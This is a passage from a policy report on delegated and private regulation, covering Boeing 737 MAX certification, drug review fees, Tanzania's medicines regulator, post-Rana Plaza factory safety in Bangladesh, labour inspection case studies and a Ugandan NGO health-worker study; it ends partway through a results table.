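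1. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.
2. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Calling it new might have meant more certification work and more training for pilots. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this.
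3. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA flight-test staff knew. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.
4. That year the FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without understanding how powerful it had become.

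The FAA gave Boeing more of the certification work on the 737 MAX over time, delegating 28 of 87 certification plans at an early stage and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused the software to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Five months later the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives both death tolls, which total 346.

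Delegation does not explain everything the FAA did. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. By then the agency knew about the software and had the power to ground the aircraft, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

### What the inquiries found

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating and blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), refers to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the causes, the last meaning that the people representing the FAA also worked for Boeing. Business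 Jet Traveler adds faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and notes that the FAA missed its own chances to change the course of the aircraft's development.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A review by aviation authorities from several countries, published in October 2019, also found signs of such pressure and concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it.

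A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound, and it doubted that the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had kept all the work. This is plausible for routine tasks, such as checking that a seat meets a known standard. But MCAS was a new kind of risk on this aircraft, and the FAA could not decide how closely to examine it without first learning what it did. Boeing controlled that information. An AI developer that chooses what its hired auditors can see has a similar advantage.

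### The 2020 law and the changes since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA must approve each person in a manufacturer's certification unit, and assigns its own advisers to them.
- Manufacturers must give the FAA information about systems critical to safety, and tell it when those systems change.
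- The FAA cannot delegate certain decisions about new kinds of design until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Anyone at the company who interferes with a unit member's work for the FAA can face a civil penalty.

These rules address the failures in the MAX's certification fairly closely. They work only if the FAA has enough experts to use the information, because advisers and approvals also take up staff time.

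An expert panel created by the Act found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, though nobody died. The FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

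In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small sum for a company that sells single aircraft for tens of millions of dollars. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. This allegedly happened more than two years after the law made such pressure punishable. The unit member had refused, at least at first, and the FAA found out, so the new protections may have helped.

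Later that month the FAA started letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again. It had withdrawn that authority in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which gives the agency a regular chance to compare Boeing's standards with its own. A regulator can make that comparison only if it still has people who know how to do the certification work.

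| | Drug review fees | Delegated aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the reviewers | The FDA | Mostly Boeing |
| Where industry has influence | Deadlines and procedures, renegotiated every five years | The careers of the people who check its products |
| What the regulator learns directly | The contents of each application, including trial results | The work it keeps, plus what the company reports |
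| If the company refuses to pay | It cannot normally get a drug reviewed | The FAA would need many more engineers |
| Main legal protection | Minimum public spending | FAA approval of unit members, and penalties for interference |

Drug review fees and delegated aircraft certification both save public money, but the fees leave the state with more of the expertise. A Boeing engineer who doubts a flight-control system may answer to a manager who decides on the engineer's promotion, whereas the pressure on an FDA reviewer with doubts about a drug's safety may come from a deadline.

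### Can fees work in a weaker state?

Tanzania has far less tax revenue than the United States, and its medicines regulator has received little or no government funding. The Primary Health Care Performance Initiative reports that most of the regulator's money comes from industry fees. By the standards of the American rule, the regulator looks captured by industry or abandoned by the state.

Tanzania's medicines regulator has nevertheless become one of the most respected in Africa. The World Health Organization (WHO) rates national regulators on a four-level scale. In 2018 Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, the second highest and the WHO's target for regulators everywhere. WHO's *Tanzania is first African country to reach an important milestone* describes how a team of international experts assessed the agency, set up only in 2003, and required several changes before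 it met every indicator for that level. The agency, now called the Tanzania Medicines and Medical Devices Authority, kept its rating after a reassessment in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania*. The WHO has estimated that at least 30% of the world's medicines regulators have limited capacity to perform their basic tasks.

Fees suit a state that finds it hard to collect taxes. A company that wants to sell a medicine legally has to go to the regulator, so the regulator can charge it without depending on the tax office or competing with schools for money. Nigeria's data regulator also relies on fees. In Tanzania, there was hardly any public spending for the fees to displace, and the fees pay for pharmacists and chemists who work for the state.

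The American minimum-funding rule would have been nearly useless there, because it ties the required public spending to what the government spent in an earlier year, and this government had spent almost nothing. The WHO's assessments may have partly substituted for such a rule, because they give the agency a reason to keep up standards that its paying customers might not ask for. However, the assessors examine the regulator's staff, procedures and powers, so a good rating does not prove that the agency will resist pressure from a powerful importer or that the medicines on sale are safe.

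One successful agency can't show how often the method works. Tanzania's government let its regulator charge fees, keep the money and hire specialists, but other governments may take the income or appoint their friends. Regulators in small, poor markets also have to charge much less and do more with the money. A fee of $4.6 million is a small part of what a successful drug earns in the United States, but it would keep most medicines out of a poor country.

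Fees also fund some tasks more readily than others. An importer that applies to register a malaria drug pays for the review, but people who sell fake malaria pills in a market pay nothing. The regulator can use companies' fees to pay inspectors to find these sellers, but punishing them requires police and courts that function, and those depend on the rest of the state.

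## Factory safety in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 23 April 2013, a Bangladeshi government inspector ordered the evacuation of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near the capital, Dhaka, after large cracks appeared in its walls. Nobody enforced the order, and the next morning, according to Human Rights Watch, managers of the five garment factories inside persuaded workers to return and threatened some with dismissal. The building soon collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. Foreign clothing brands then paid for an inspection system that most of their suppliers obeyed. More than 13 years later, it still operates outside the state.

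### A regulator that owners could ignore

In June 2012 the labour ministry had 18 inspectors and assistant inspectors for an estimated 100,000 factories in Dhaka district, according to Human Rights Watch (2013). At one factory each per day, 250 days a year, they would have needed 22 years to visit them all. Human Rights Watch's *Failure of Government and Company Interventions* puts the national total before the collapse at 76 factory inspectors. *The Readymade Garment Sector* (Mawla, Chawdhury and Mina, 2013) reports 56 inspectors for 103 posts that October.

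The inspectorate had wide legal powers. It registered factories, approved their floor plans, checked safety, wages and working hours, and could take owners to the labour court. The law allowed imprisonment for safety violations, but the usual penalty was a fine of about $13. A hypothetical $200,000 repair would have been cheaper than the fines only if the owner expected more than 15,000 of them.

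The inspectorate also lacked independence. Officials told Human Rights Watch that they usually warned factories before a visit to stay on good terms with managers. Mawla and colleagues, working for the anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh, reported that inspectors took bribes to skip checks and were often afraid to act against well-connected owners.

Clothing made up almost 80% of Bangladesh's exports. The Daily Star's *Garment trade wields power* cites analysts who counted 31 factory owners among the 300 members of parliament. Owners replied that their influence was vastly overstated. But in 2011 a government minister told Human Rights Watch that improving workers' rights would be "impossible" while factory owners were senior members of political parties.

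The owners' association, BGMEA, did some of the state's work. No factory could export clothes without its approval, and it issued fire safety certificates. After the collapse, a task force rechecked factories that the association had certified and found 34 that did not comply.

The brands' own audits had not protected workers either. One factory owner told Human Rights Watch that, before Rana Plaza, inspectors counted fire extinguishers but did not ask how many workers could use them.

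### How the Accord worked

Companies and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh on 13 May 2013, less than three weeks after the collapse. The Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network counts 43 companies from 13 countries among the first signatories, along with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi ones. By July 2015 the Accord had 220 company signatories, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Unions held half the seats in the Accord's governing bodies, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, provided an independent chair.

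The programme worked as follows:

1. Each company paid a yearly fee that rose with the amount of clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000.
2. Independent engineers inspected the companies' supplier factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards.
3. The Accord published the results, with a repair plan and deadlines for each factory.
4. The factory owner paid for the repairs. The brands promised to agree prices or other terms that made this affordable.
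5. If an owner failed to make the repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from the factory.
6. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

The Accord started with foreign engineers because Bangladesh had too few available, Common Dreams (2014) reported. By 2018 it had barred more than 100 factories from supplying its member brands. The unions used their right to arbitration to bring cases against two brands in 2016, and in January 2018 one of them agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

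Voluntary schemes usually need a threat of law behind them, and in Bangladesh that threat came from abroad. The brands, whose customers were calling for boycotts, signed the Accord, a contract that foreign courts could enforce, so holding them to it did not depend on Bangladeshi courts. The Bangladeshi government and factory owners also came under pressure. In June 2013, about six weeks after the signing, the United States announced that it was suspending trade privileges for Bangladeshi goods, and European governments threatened to withdraw theirs.

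A factory may keep making a company's clothes after the company cuts it off. Walmart had removed Tazreen Fashions from its list of authorised suppliers, but the factory was still making Walmart clothes as a subcontractor when a fire there killed 112 people in November 2012.

### The companies' own Alliance

Walmart, Gap and several other North American companies refused to sign the Accord because they feared open-ended legal liability. They set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also ran for five years, inspected suppliers, published progress and dropped factories that did not make repairs. By early 2015 it had 26 member companies and was overseeing 587 factories. Unions could advise it but had no vote and no right to take a member to arbitration.

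When the Alliance closed in December 2018, 93% of the repairs at its factories were complete, and 428 factories had finished all the main items in their original plans, according to Just Style's account of the Alliance's final report. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the Alliance had also dropped 178 factories for lack of progress.

Dropping the worst factories raises the average repair rate reported. If 600 factories remained with 93% of their repairs complete, and the 178 dropped factories had completed 40% (both the 600 and the 40% are invented), the rate for all 778 would have been about 81%. The Accord's figures have the same flaw, though it dropped fewer factories from a larger total.

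The Alliance's repair rate was about as high as the Accord's, which suggests that owners repaired their factories mainly for fear of losing customers. The unions' legal rights mattered more for holding the brands to their commitment. When the Alliance's five years ended, its members went back to making their own arrangements and planned to hire a local monitoring company, while the Accord's signatories renewed their agreement.

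### What changed for workers and owners

The Clean Clothes Campaign, a witness to the original agreement, reports that by the time of the dispute over the Accord's future, the Accord had identified more than 100,000 hazards and factories had corrected 89% of them. More than 1.7 million workers had taken part in the Accord's safety training, according to the Campaign, which warned that serious dangers remained.

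Estimates of how many workers the two programmes covered depend on who counts as a garment worker. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that they covered 2,256 factories and 3.2 million workers in March 2017, about 63% of people making clothes for export. That estimate includes many small subcontractors, which are the hardest factories to find and often have worse conditions. On a lower estimate of 3.85 million workers in the industry, the programmes covered about 71%.

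Garment workers told researchers for the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018) that conditions had improved. Their answers can't show how much of the improvement came from the Accord or the Alliance, because the government had also raised the industry's minimum wage by 77% in December 2013 and other reforms were under way.

Clothing exports grew from about $20 billion in 2013 to more than $30 billion in 2018, so safety costs clearly did not ruin the industry, though it might have grown faster or slower without them. The burden was uneven, and many small factories in rented or shared buildings closed. Owners who stayed open complained that the Accord and the Alliance sometimes demanded different repairs for the same fault. The brands had paid for inspectors, which cost them far less than making the buildings safe would have, and owners complained that they had paid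 for the repairs themselves while the brands' prices stayed the same. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) describes this pressure from buyers as a "sourcing squeeze".

### The factories left to the government

About 1,500 garment factories supplied neither group of brands, and the government assessed them with help from the ILO and money from Canada, the Netherlands and Britain. Shipar (2016), then the ministry's most senior civil servant, reported the results in *Steps taken by Ministry of Labour & Employment and Other Related Stakeholders*. Of 1,549 factories, the programme rated 538 green, 748 yellow, 238 amber and 25 red, the most dangerous category.

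Repairs then moved slowly. Three years after the collapse, officials had sent repair plans to 977 factories, received 29 completed plans back and approved five. Just Style, citing the state's own figures, reports that 793 of the factories were still active in July 2021 and had completed 48% of their repairs. Another 630 had closed.

| | Accord | Alliance | Government programme |
|---|---|---|---|
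| Who paid for inspections | Brands | Brands | Foreign governments, through the ILO |
| Factories | More than 1,600 | 587 in early 2015 | 1,549 |
| Workers' role | Half the governing seats | Advisory | Unions sat on a national committee with employers and officials |
| Main penalty for owners | Loss of all signatories' orders | Loss of all members' orders | Prosecution in slow labour courts |
| Repairs complete | 89%, under the 2018 renewal | 93%, in December 2018 | 48%, in July 2021, at factories still active |

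This comparison is somewhat unfair to the government. The factories it oversaw were weaker to begin with, and many had no large foreign customer to keep. An official of the inspectorate argued that some owners had closed because they could not pay for the repairs, and the repair rate does not count these closures as progress. Closing a factory protects workers from the collapse of that building, but the owner may reopen in another that nobody inspects.

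Officials had approved only five repair plans by April 2016, which the owners' lack of money does not explain. The government lacked engineers, published little about repairs and was lenient with owners who did not comply. The inspectorate filed 213 cases against garment factory owners in 2015, but such cases could take years in a labour court. Brands can put pressure on owners faster because they can cancel an order in a day.

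### A larger inspectorate

While brands ran their own inspections, the state expanded its inspectorate from 314 posts of all kinds to 993, including 575 for inspectors. The inspectorate's budget grew fivefold, from 63 million taka in 2013–14 to 315 million taka (about $4.1 million) in 2015–16. The fire service increased its inspectors from 50 to 268.

| Date | Labour inspectors at work |
|---|---|
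| October 2013 | 56 |
| April 2016 | 277 |
| 2022 | 311 |
| 2026 | 441 |

Foreign governments helped pay for the training. Between January 2014 and March 2016, the inspectorate recorded 1,268 attendances at 70 courses. The governments' $24.5 million programme with the ILO equalled about six years of the inspectorate's enlarged budget. The ILO's *Rana Plaza Two Years On* credits the reforms with making the inspectorate and fire service better able to monitor factories, though the ILO was partly assessing its own work.

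The brands' programmes probably did not cause this growth. In July 2013, when Bangladesh risked losing access to its main export markets, it had promised the European Union, the United States and the ILO that it would strengthen the inspectorate. More than a thousand deaths had also made inaction much harder to defend.

The private programmes brought cases to the state. When their engineers thought a building might be in immediate danger, they could refer it to a joint review panel. By April 2016 the panel had visited 150 factories, 117 of them from the Accord and the Alliance. It closed 39, partly closed 42 and let 69 stay open on conditions. The inspectorate also published 712 Accord and 543 Alliance assessment reports on its website. Officials could have learned a great deal from these reports if they had the time and engineering knowledge to use them.

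Recruitment then slowed. In 2022 the inspectorate had only 34 more inspectors than in 2016, and 264 of its 575 posts were vacant, according to The Financial Express (2022). The civil service commission had recommended 135 candidates by March of that year, but only 57 had started work. The others were waiting for medical checks and police vetting.

### The court case and the council

In 2017 the government set up a Remediation Coordination Cell to bring together the labour inspectorate, the fire service and the building authorities. The cell was to supervise repairs at factories outside the Accord and the Alliance and eventually take over the private programmes' work. The Accord's signatories renewed their agreement in 2018 and promised to hand over inspections once there was a credible national regulator.

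The government and the factory owners wanted an earlier handover, and a 2018 High Court ruling gave them the means to force one. In a case brought by a factory that the Accord had cut off from its brands, the court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office by 30 November. The Accord appealed, and in May 2019 the Supreme Court accepted an agreement between the Accord and BGMEA that gave the Accord 281 working days to transfer its work.

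On 1 June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council (RMG stands for ready-made garment), rather than the government's cell, took over the staff, infrastructure and inspections of the Accord's Dhaka office. The council is a private nonprofit whose board seats are split equally among brands, unions and factory owners. Owners therefore gained a third of the seats on the board of the organisation that inspects them, while the unions' share fell from a half to a third.

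Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020) argue in *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* that the state undermined an effective private regulator. They attribute this resistance to fears that workers with more power would threaten managers' control over one of the world's largest and cheapest garment workforces.

The government had reasonable objections to the Accord. It could ruin a Bangladeshi business, but Bangladeshi voters had no say in how the Accord was run. Factory owners paid for the repairs but had no seat in its governance. In 2018 one labour official asked how long the country should depend on foreigners. These objections were weaker because the state's own programme was making less progress on repairs.

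Progress was slow under the council. More than 1,000 factories were behind schedule when it took over, and about 18 months later 1,039 had still not finished, according to The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left*. The labour activist Kalpana Akhter complained that the council had inspected too few factories during the pandemic. In 2024, council officials told BenarNews that slower repairs were putting workers at risk (*Safety reforms in Bangladesh garment sector risk 'losing momentum'*).

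### Private and public inspection in 2026

The council now covers more factories than the Accord did. According to the International Accord, which continues the brands' agreement with the unions, the programme included 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers at the end of September 2026. The brands renewed the agreement in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension of three more.

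According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), inspectors had recorded 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards by the end of June and confirmed the repair of 81%. Factories said they had fixed another 7%, or about 11,000 hazards, but the council had not yet checked these. The 81% isn't directly comparable with the Accord's earlier 89%, because inspectors have since found many new hazards and the calculation method changed in January 2026.

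Boiler repairs are much further behind. The Accord had left boilers to a government office, and in July 2017 one exploded at the Multifabs factory, killing 13 people. The council has since inspected 3,128 of the 4,007 boilers at its factories and found 23,871 faults. It had confirmed repairs for only 13% of these faults, although factories had reported 73% as ready to check or already corrected. Critical faults received quicker attention. Of the 641 boilers that had them, the council had confirmed repairs to 51%, and the other 49% were shut down, some permanently.

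The state inspectorate has also grown since 2022, but its 441 inspectors are still fewer than the 575 posts of a decade ago, and they cover every industry. In *Bangladesh’s roadmap is stalling*, the global union federation IndustriALL doubts that they could meaningfully carry out the 85 inspections a day that the government claims. The number itself is possible, since it amounts to about one visit per inspector every five days. In 2015 the government reported 31,836 inspections, or roughly 127 each working day, with far fewer staff. These totals do not show what inspectors do during a visit, which matters more than the number of visits.

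Workplace accidents killed 1,190 people across all industries in 2025, up from 905 the year before. These figures include many workplaces that the Accord never covered, so they are weak evidence about safety in garment factories, but they show how much work remains for a public inspectorate.

Bangladesh ratified two ILO conventions on workplace safety in 2025, and its parliament passed a new labour law in April 2026. The law gives workers the right to refuse hazardous work without punishment, extends the requirement for safety committees from factories to all workplaces with at least 50 workers, and sets up a fund for people injured at work. In *A Game Changer?*, Nasim, a labour lawyer who served on the government's reform commission, thinks the law's effect will depend on detailed rules that officials have yet to write and on the bodies that enforce them.

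Foreign support for the inspectorate continues. In 2026 the ILO invited bids to finish the national inspection policy, write manuals and train officials to bring court cases. The European Union acknowledged "certain efforts" on independent inspections in March but still asked for enough properly trained inspectors. In July the labour minister asked the ILO for more technical help.

Owners also remain active in politics. Uddin (2026) found from candidates' official declarations that at least 17 garment factory owners and relatives stood in the February 2026 parliamentary election (*17 apparel owners, family members join 2026 parliamentary race*).

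### Did the Accord bypass the state?

Within a year of the collapse, IHRB's *The Rana Plaza Tragedy in Bangladesh* reported the complaint that the brands had built a parallel system through the Accord. Much of that complaint is true. The best-funded engineers worked for the brands, owners feared the brands more than the labour court, and the council has since taken on boiler safety, which used to be the state's job.

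Crowding out would have meant the state doing less, but Bangladesh's inspectorate had several times as many inspectors in 2016 as in 2013, and five times the budget. The Accord also had little to displace, since factory disasters in 2005, 2006, 2010 and 2012 had killed more than 200 people in total without producing a working inspectorate. The stagnation between 2016 and 2022 looks more like crowding out, because ministers may have felt less urgency while brands were watching the main exporters. However, the government had created the posts and was recruiting for them, so slow hiring explains the vacancies more directly.

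The Accord's supporters can argue instead that it set a standard for the state to adopt. The joint review panel and the published reports showed officials what a serious inspection looked like. The right to refuse dangerous work was in the Accord in 2013 and is now in national law. But Nasim traces the new law to a complaint that union delegates made to the ILO in 2019, after years of little progress, and to the reform plan the government had to produce in response. Workers may have found it easier to demand the right because some factories already recognised it, but the law's history does not clearly show that the Accord contributed.

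The argument is weakest on enforcement. The Accord's signatories had promised to transfer a working inspection service to the state, including its engineers and detailed records of more than 1,600 factories. Employers and the courts forced the Accord out before the government cell meant to take over was ready. The engineers and their knowledge stayed in Bangladesh, but in a private organisation.

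The state could still take over the safety work before the brands' current agreement ends in 2029, by hiring the council's engineers and acquiring its files. It would not gain the brands' power to cancel orders, so a public inspector who found cracks in a wall would need a prompt court order and police willing to keep the building empty, even if the owner were a member of parliament.

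## Private programmes and the state's own staff: labour inspectors and health workers

Bangladesh's inspectorate grew while foreign brands ran their own inspections, but we can't tell from one country's staff totals how a private programme affects public employees. Researchers have looked more closely at factories in the Dominican Republic, Mexico, the Czech Republic and Indonesia, and at villages in Uganda. The private factory programmes mostly worked alongside state inspectors or did work that the state neglected. In Uganda, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) hired some of the state's health workers, and infant deaths appear to have risen in the villages where it did so.

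### Two kinds of inspector in the Dominican Republic

Foreign brands send auditors into Dominican factories to check their codes of conduct, and the labour ministry sends inspectors to enforce the law. In *Complementary Labor Regulation*, a case study of the two systems, Amengual (2010) found that state inspectors and private auditors came to cover different problems, although nobody had planned how to share the work, because each had a comparative advantage in some of them. He concludes that voluntary private schemes can reinforce state regulation instead of displacing it. In Bangladesh, by contrast, the brands and the government agreed to divide safety oversight for five years, according to the research centre IGC.

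Comparative advantage means being relatively better at one task than at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one week an auditor can check the machines in four factories or resolve one dispute over a dismissal, while an inspector can check two factories or resolve two disputes. If both split their time equally, together they check three factories and resolve one and a half disputes a week. If the auditor only checks machines and the inspector only resolves disputes, they check four factories and resolve two disputes. This gain depends on the state having an inspector who is good at one of the tasks.

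The Dominican Republic had such inspectors largely because of foreign pressure. Piore and Schrank's *Toward Managed Flexibility* (2007) lists it among the countries that gave labour enforcement new money and staff. Schrank's *Professionalization and Probity in a Patrimonial State* (2018) traces the country's rewritten labour laws and revived ministry to labour standards that the United States had attached to trade. The work describes officials responding to that pressure by relying on skilled inspectors who use their own judgement. The ministry was therefore already improving for other reasons when the private auditors arrived.

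Schrank (2014), in *Improving Labor Inspections Systems*, explains why the inspectors' judgement matters. Some employers break the law to save money, and others because they don't know the rules or can't run a factory well enough to afford to follow them. A fine may drive an ignorant employer out of business or underground, while advice gives a dishonest one more time to cheat. Dominican inspectors cover most of labour law and can choose to advise an employer, but only the courts can impose a penalty, even when the employer is dishonest. Legislators often withhold that power from inspectors because they fear that inspectors would use it to demand bribes.

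Private organisations have also trained public inspectors directly. Social Accountability International (SAI), which sets a private labour standard for factories, ran a project in the Dominican Republic, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala. SAI's *Comply & Win* (2020) reports that the project trained 492 inspectors, and describes how Dominican farm producers and workers' rights groups helped inspectors develop a procedure for visiting farms. Trained inspectors and a farm-visit procedure are useful to a ministry after a project ends, but the number trained doesn't show whether inspections improved.

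### Hewlett-Packard's suppliers in Mexico and the Czech Republic

*Complements or Substitutes?* (Locke, Rissing and Pal, 2013) draws on the American computer company Hewlett-Packard's audits of 276 suppliers from 2003 to 2009. Only seven suppliers complied with the whole code at their last audit. *Transnational Private Regulation and Labour Regimes in Indonesia and China* also notes that companies' labour rules are rarely carried out in full.

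The researchers also conducted more than 70 interviews and compared four factories in detail. Two manufacturers, which they call Alpha and Beta, each had a plant in Mexico and another in the Czech Republic doing similar work for Hewlett-Packard. The company, the code and the type of work were the same in both countries, so the comparison isolates the effect of each country's institutions better than most case studies.

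Locke and colleagues call private enforcement a complement when it works alongside active state enforcement, and a substitute when it addresses problems that a weak authority does not. Such a substitute does not necessarily displace state enforcement, because the state may have been doing nothing about these problems before the company arrived.

Factory workers employed through staffing agencies had problems in both countries. In Mexico, Alpha's agencies tested job applicants for pregnancy, and workers were fired and rehired on 15-day contracts so that they never qualified for full benefits. The Mexican authorities rarely enforced the labour law. Hewlett-Packard stopped the pregnancy tests, but it was a local labour rights group, CEREAL, that exposed the 15-day contracts, a year after Hewlett-Packard had audited Alpha.

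CEREAL, the factories and an industry association then developed their own way of settling complaints in Guadalajara, which they called "the Accord" (unrelated to the Bangladesh agreement). CEREAL took a worker's complaint to the factory's personnel manager, who investigated and, if the complaint was valid, compensated the worker as Mexican law required. By 2007 CEREAL had handled 237 cases and settled 78% of them by talking to the employer, while 47 led to lawsuits. Its staff said a case took one to three months this way and one to three years in court.

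The Guadalajara system still depended on the state. Workers had to file a complaint with a court within two months or lose their claim, and national law set how much severance pay was due. The system may also have made slow courts easier to tolerate, but the study did not measure whether Mexican officials did less as a result.

The Czech government, by contrast, had strengthened the rights of agency workers in 2004 and was enforcing labour law more actively. It fined 810 organisations for breaking employment law in 2006 and 2,196 in 2008, and the total value of the fines more than quadrupled. Hewlett-Packard's auditors found that Alpha was paying agency workers for overtime without the 25% premium the law required, and Alpha corrected this. A state inspector might never have checked that factory's payroll, but the auditors did, and Alpha had good reason to think that the state would punish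 the underpayment.

Locke and colleagues call the private audits of pollution and waste complementary in both countries. That description fits Mexico less well, because they also report that its environmental agency had limited capacity to inspect electronics factories. The audit scores suggest that the gap between the two regions depends on the issue. In Central and Eastern Europe, 88% of suppliers fully met the labour section of the code, compared with 25% in Latin America. For the environmental section, the figures were 48% and 39%. These are regional averages, so differences between suppliers could explain part of the pattern.

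Hewlett-Packard arranged the researchers' access to the factories. The researchers interviewed no assembly workers because they could not protect them from punishment, but they consulted labour rights groups, which had also documented improvements. However, the researchers found no private replacement for the state in protecting workers' freedom to organise, and short contracts made organising very difficult.

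Guasti, Amengual and Distelhorst (2024) found that private monitoring raised workers' expectations of export factories to about the level they held for factories monitored by government regulators. The finding concerns expectations, not measured conditions. If those expectations are accurate, private monitoring benefits workers, though it may also give them less reason to demand public inspectors.

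### When an outside programme sent factories back to the state

Better Work is a programme run by the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private investment arm. It assesses garment factories and reports violations to the brands that buy from them. *Reinforcing the State* (Amengual and Chirot, 2016) examines whether the programme's Indonesian branch made the state's own procedures matter more.

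Amengual and Chirot compared four districts with different levels of union activity and interviewed 189 factory managers, officials and union leaders, as well as the programme's staff and buyers. They also built a data set of 372 garment factories inside and outside the programme. Better Work (2016) published a summary of the study, and the researchers name the International Labour Organization among their sponsors. The programme therefore had an interest in a good result, but half of the findings are unfavourable.

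The unfavourable findings concern temporary contracts. Indonesian law limits these to three years and to certain kinds of work, and employers must submit them to the district labour office for approval. Better Work told factories to get the approvals. In Jakarta, Bogor and Semarang, officials approved contracts without checking closely whether they were legal, and the unions did not campaign on the issue. The factories got the approvals and kept renewing temporary contracts.

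Unions in a fourth district, Subang, did press officials to end the abuse. But the law did not say whether garment work counts as seasonal or continuous. Better Work had to follow the national labour ministry's interpretation, which was too weak for the programme to demand more from the factories.

Minimum wages turned out differently. After huge strikes around Jakarta in 2012 and 2013, many districts raised their minimum wage by 40% to 70% in a year. A garment factory could legally pay less than the new minimum for a time, but it needed the consent of at least half its workers, a financial audit and the provincial governor's approval. It also had to pay at least the previous year's minimum. Many factories made illegal private deals instead, often with the support of local officials.

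Better Work refused to accept the questionable approvals. It reported the factories to their buyers, told the ministry what was happening and passed the ministry's rulings to factories and local governments. Where unions had won increases of 30% or more, half of the factories in the programme went through the legal process, compared with 28% of the others. In Bogor, eight of the nine factories in the programme did.

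| Issue and place | Union pressure | Ministry's interpretation | Did Better Work reinforce the state's procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary contracts in Jakarta, Bogor and Semarang | No | Too weak to support action | No |
| Temporary contracts in Subang | Yes | Too weak to support action | No |
| Minimum wages, where unions had won large increases | Yes | Factories must use the legal process | Yes |

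Factories join Better Work voluntarily and all of them export to major Western brands, so they might have obeyed the law more often even without it. The case studies trace how the programme put pressure on particular factories, which makes its influence more believable. The gain for workers is harder to judge, because a legal renegotiation protected them better than a secret deal but still let the factory pay less than the new minimum.

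The Indonesian evidence also suggests that Better Work's everyday work in factories may strengthen the state more than training officials directly does. Sending employers to a weak office can even do harm, since each compulsory approval gives officials another chance to ask for a bribe. Amengual and Fine (2017), in *Co‐enforcing Labor standards*, similarly argue from cases in Argentina and the United States that plans to improve inspection overlook what workers' organisations could contribute.

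### The village health workers of Uganda

Unlike these factory studies, *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) examines a private programme that was assigned at random. In June 2010, a large international NGO entered 66 villages randomly chosen from 127 poor rural villages. One of the researchers had organised the random selection and the surveys as part of the NGO's own evaluation.

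The government had tried to recruit volunteer health workers in every village about a year earlier. The volunteers visited pregnant women and young children, gave advice and basic medicines, and referred patients to clinics. When the study began, 73 villages had one volunteer and 54 had none. The NGO's workers offered similar free care, but they also earned commission on household products such as soap and fortified oil. On average they made $19 a month for 13 hours' work a week, while the government paid its workers nothing.

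The researchers surveyed households just before the NGO arrived and again in December 2012. Leaving out a term for differences between areas, their model is

*y* = *α* + *δG* + *γN* + *β*(*G* × *N*) + *ε*.

Here *y* is an outcome such as whether a household received care, *G* is 1 if the village had a government worker at the start and 0 if not, and *N* is 1 if the NGO entered. The NGO's effect is *γ* in villages without a government worker and *γ* + *β* in villages with one. Both are causal estimates because the NGO's villages were chosen at random. The difference between them, *β*, is less certain to be causal because the government had not placed its own workers at random.

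| Effect of the NGO's arrival | Villages with no government worker | Villages with a government worker |
|---|---|---|
| Government health workers per village | No clear change | Down by 0.47 |
| NGO health workers per village | Up by nearly 1 | Up by nearly 1 |
| Households receiving care from a government worker | No clear change | Down 25.2 percentage points |
| Households receiving care from an NGO worker | Up 37.1 points | Up 26.4 points |
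| Households receiving care from either | Up 31.1 points | Down 13.8 points |

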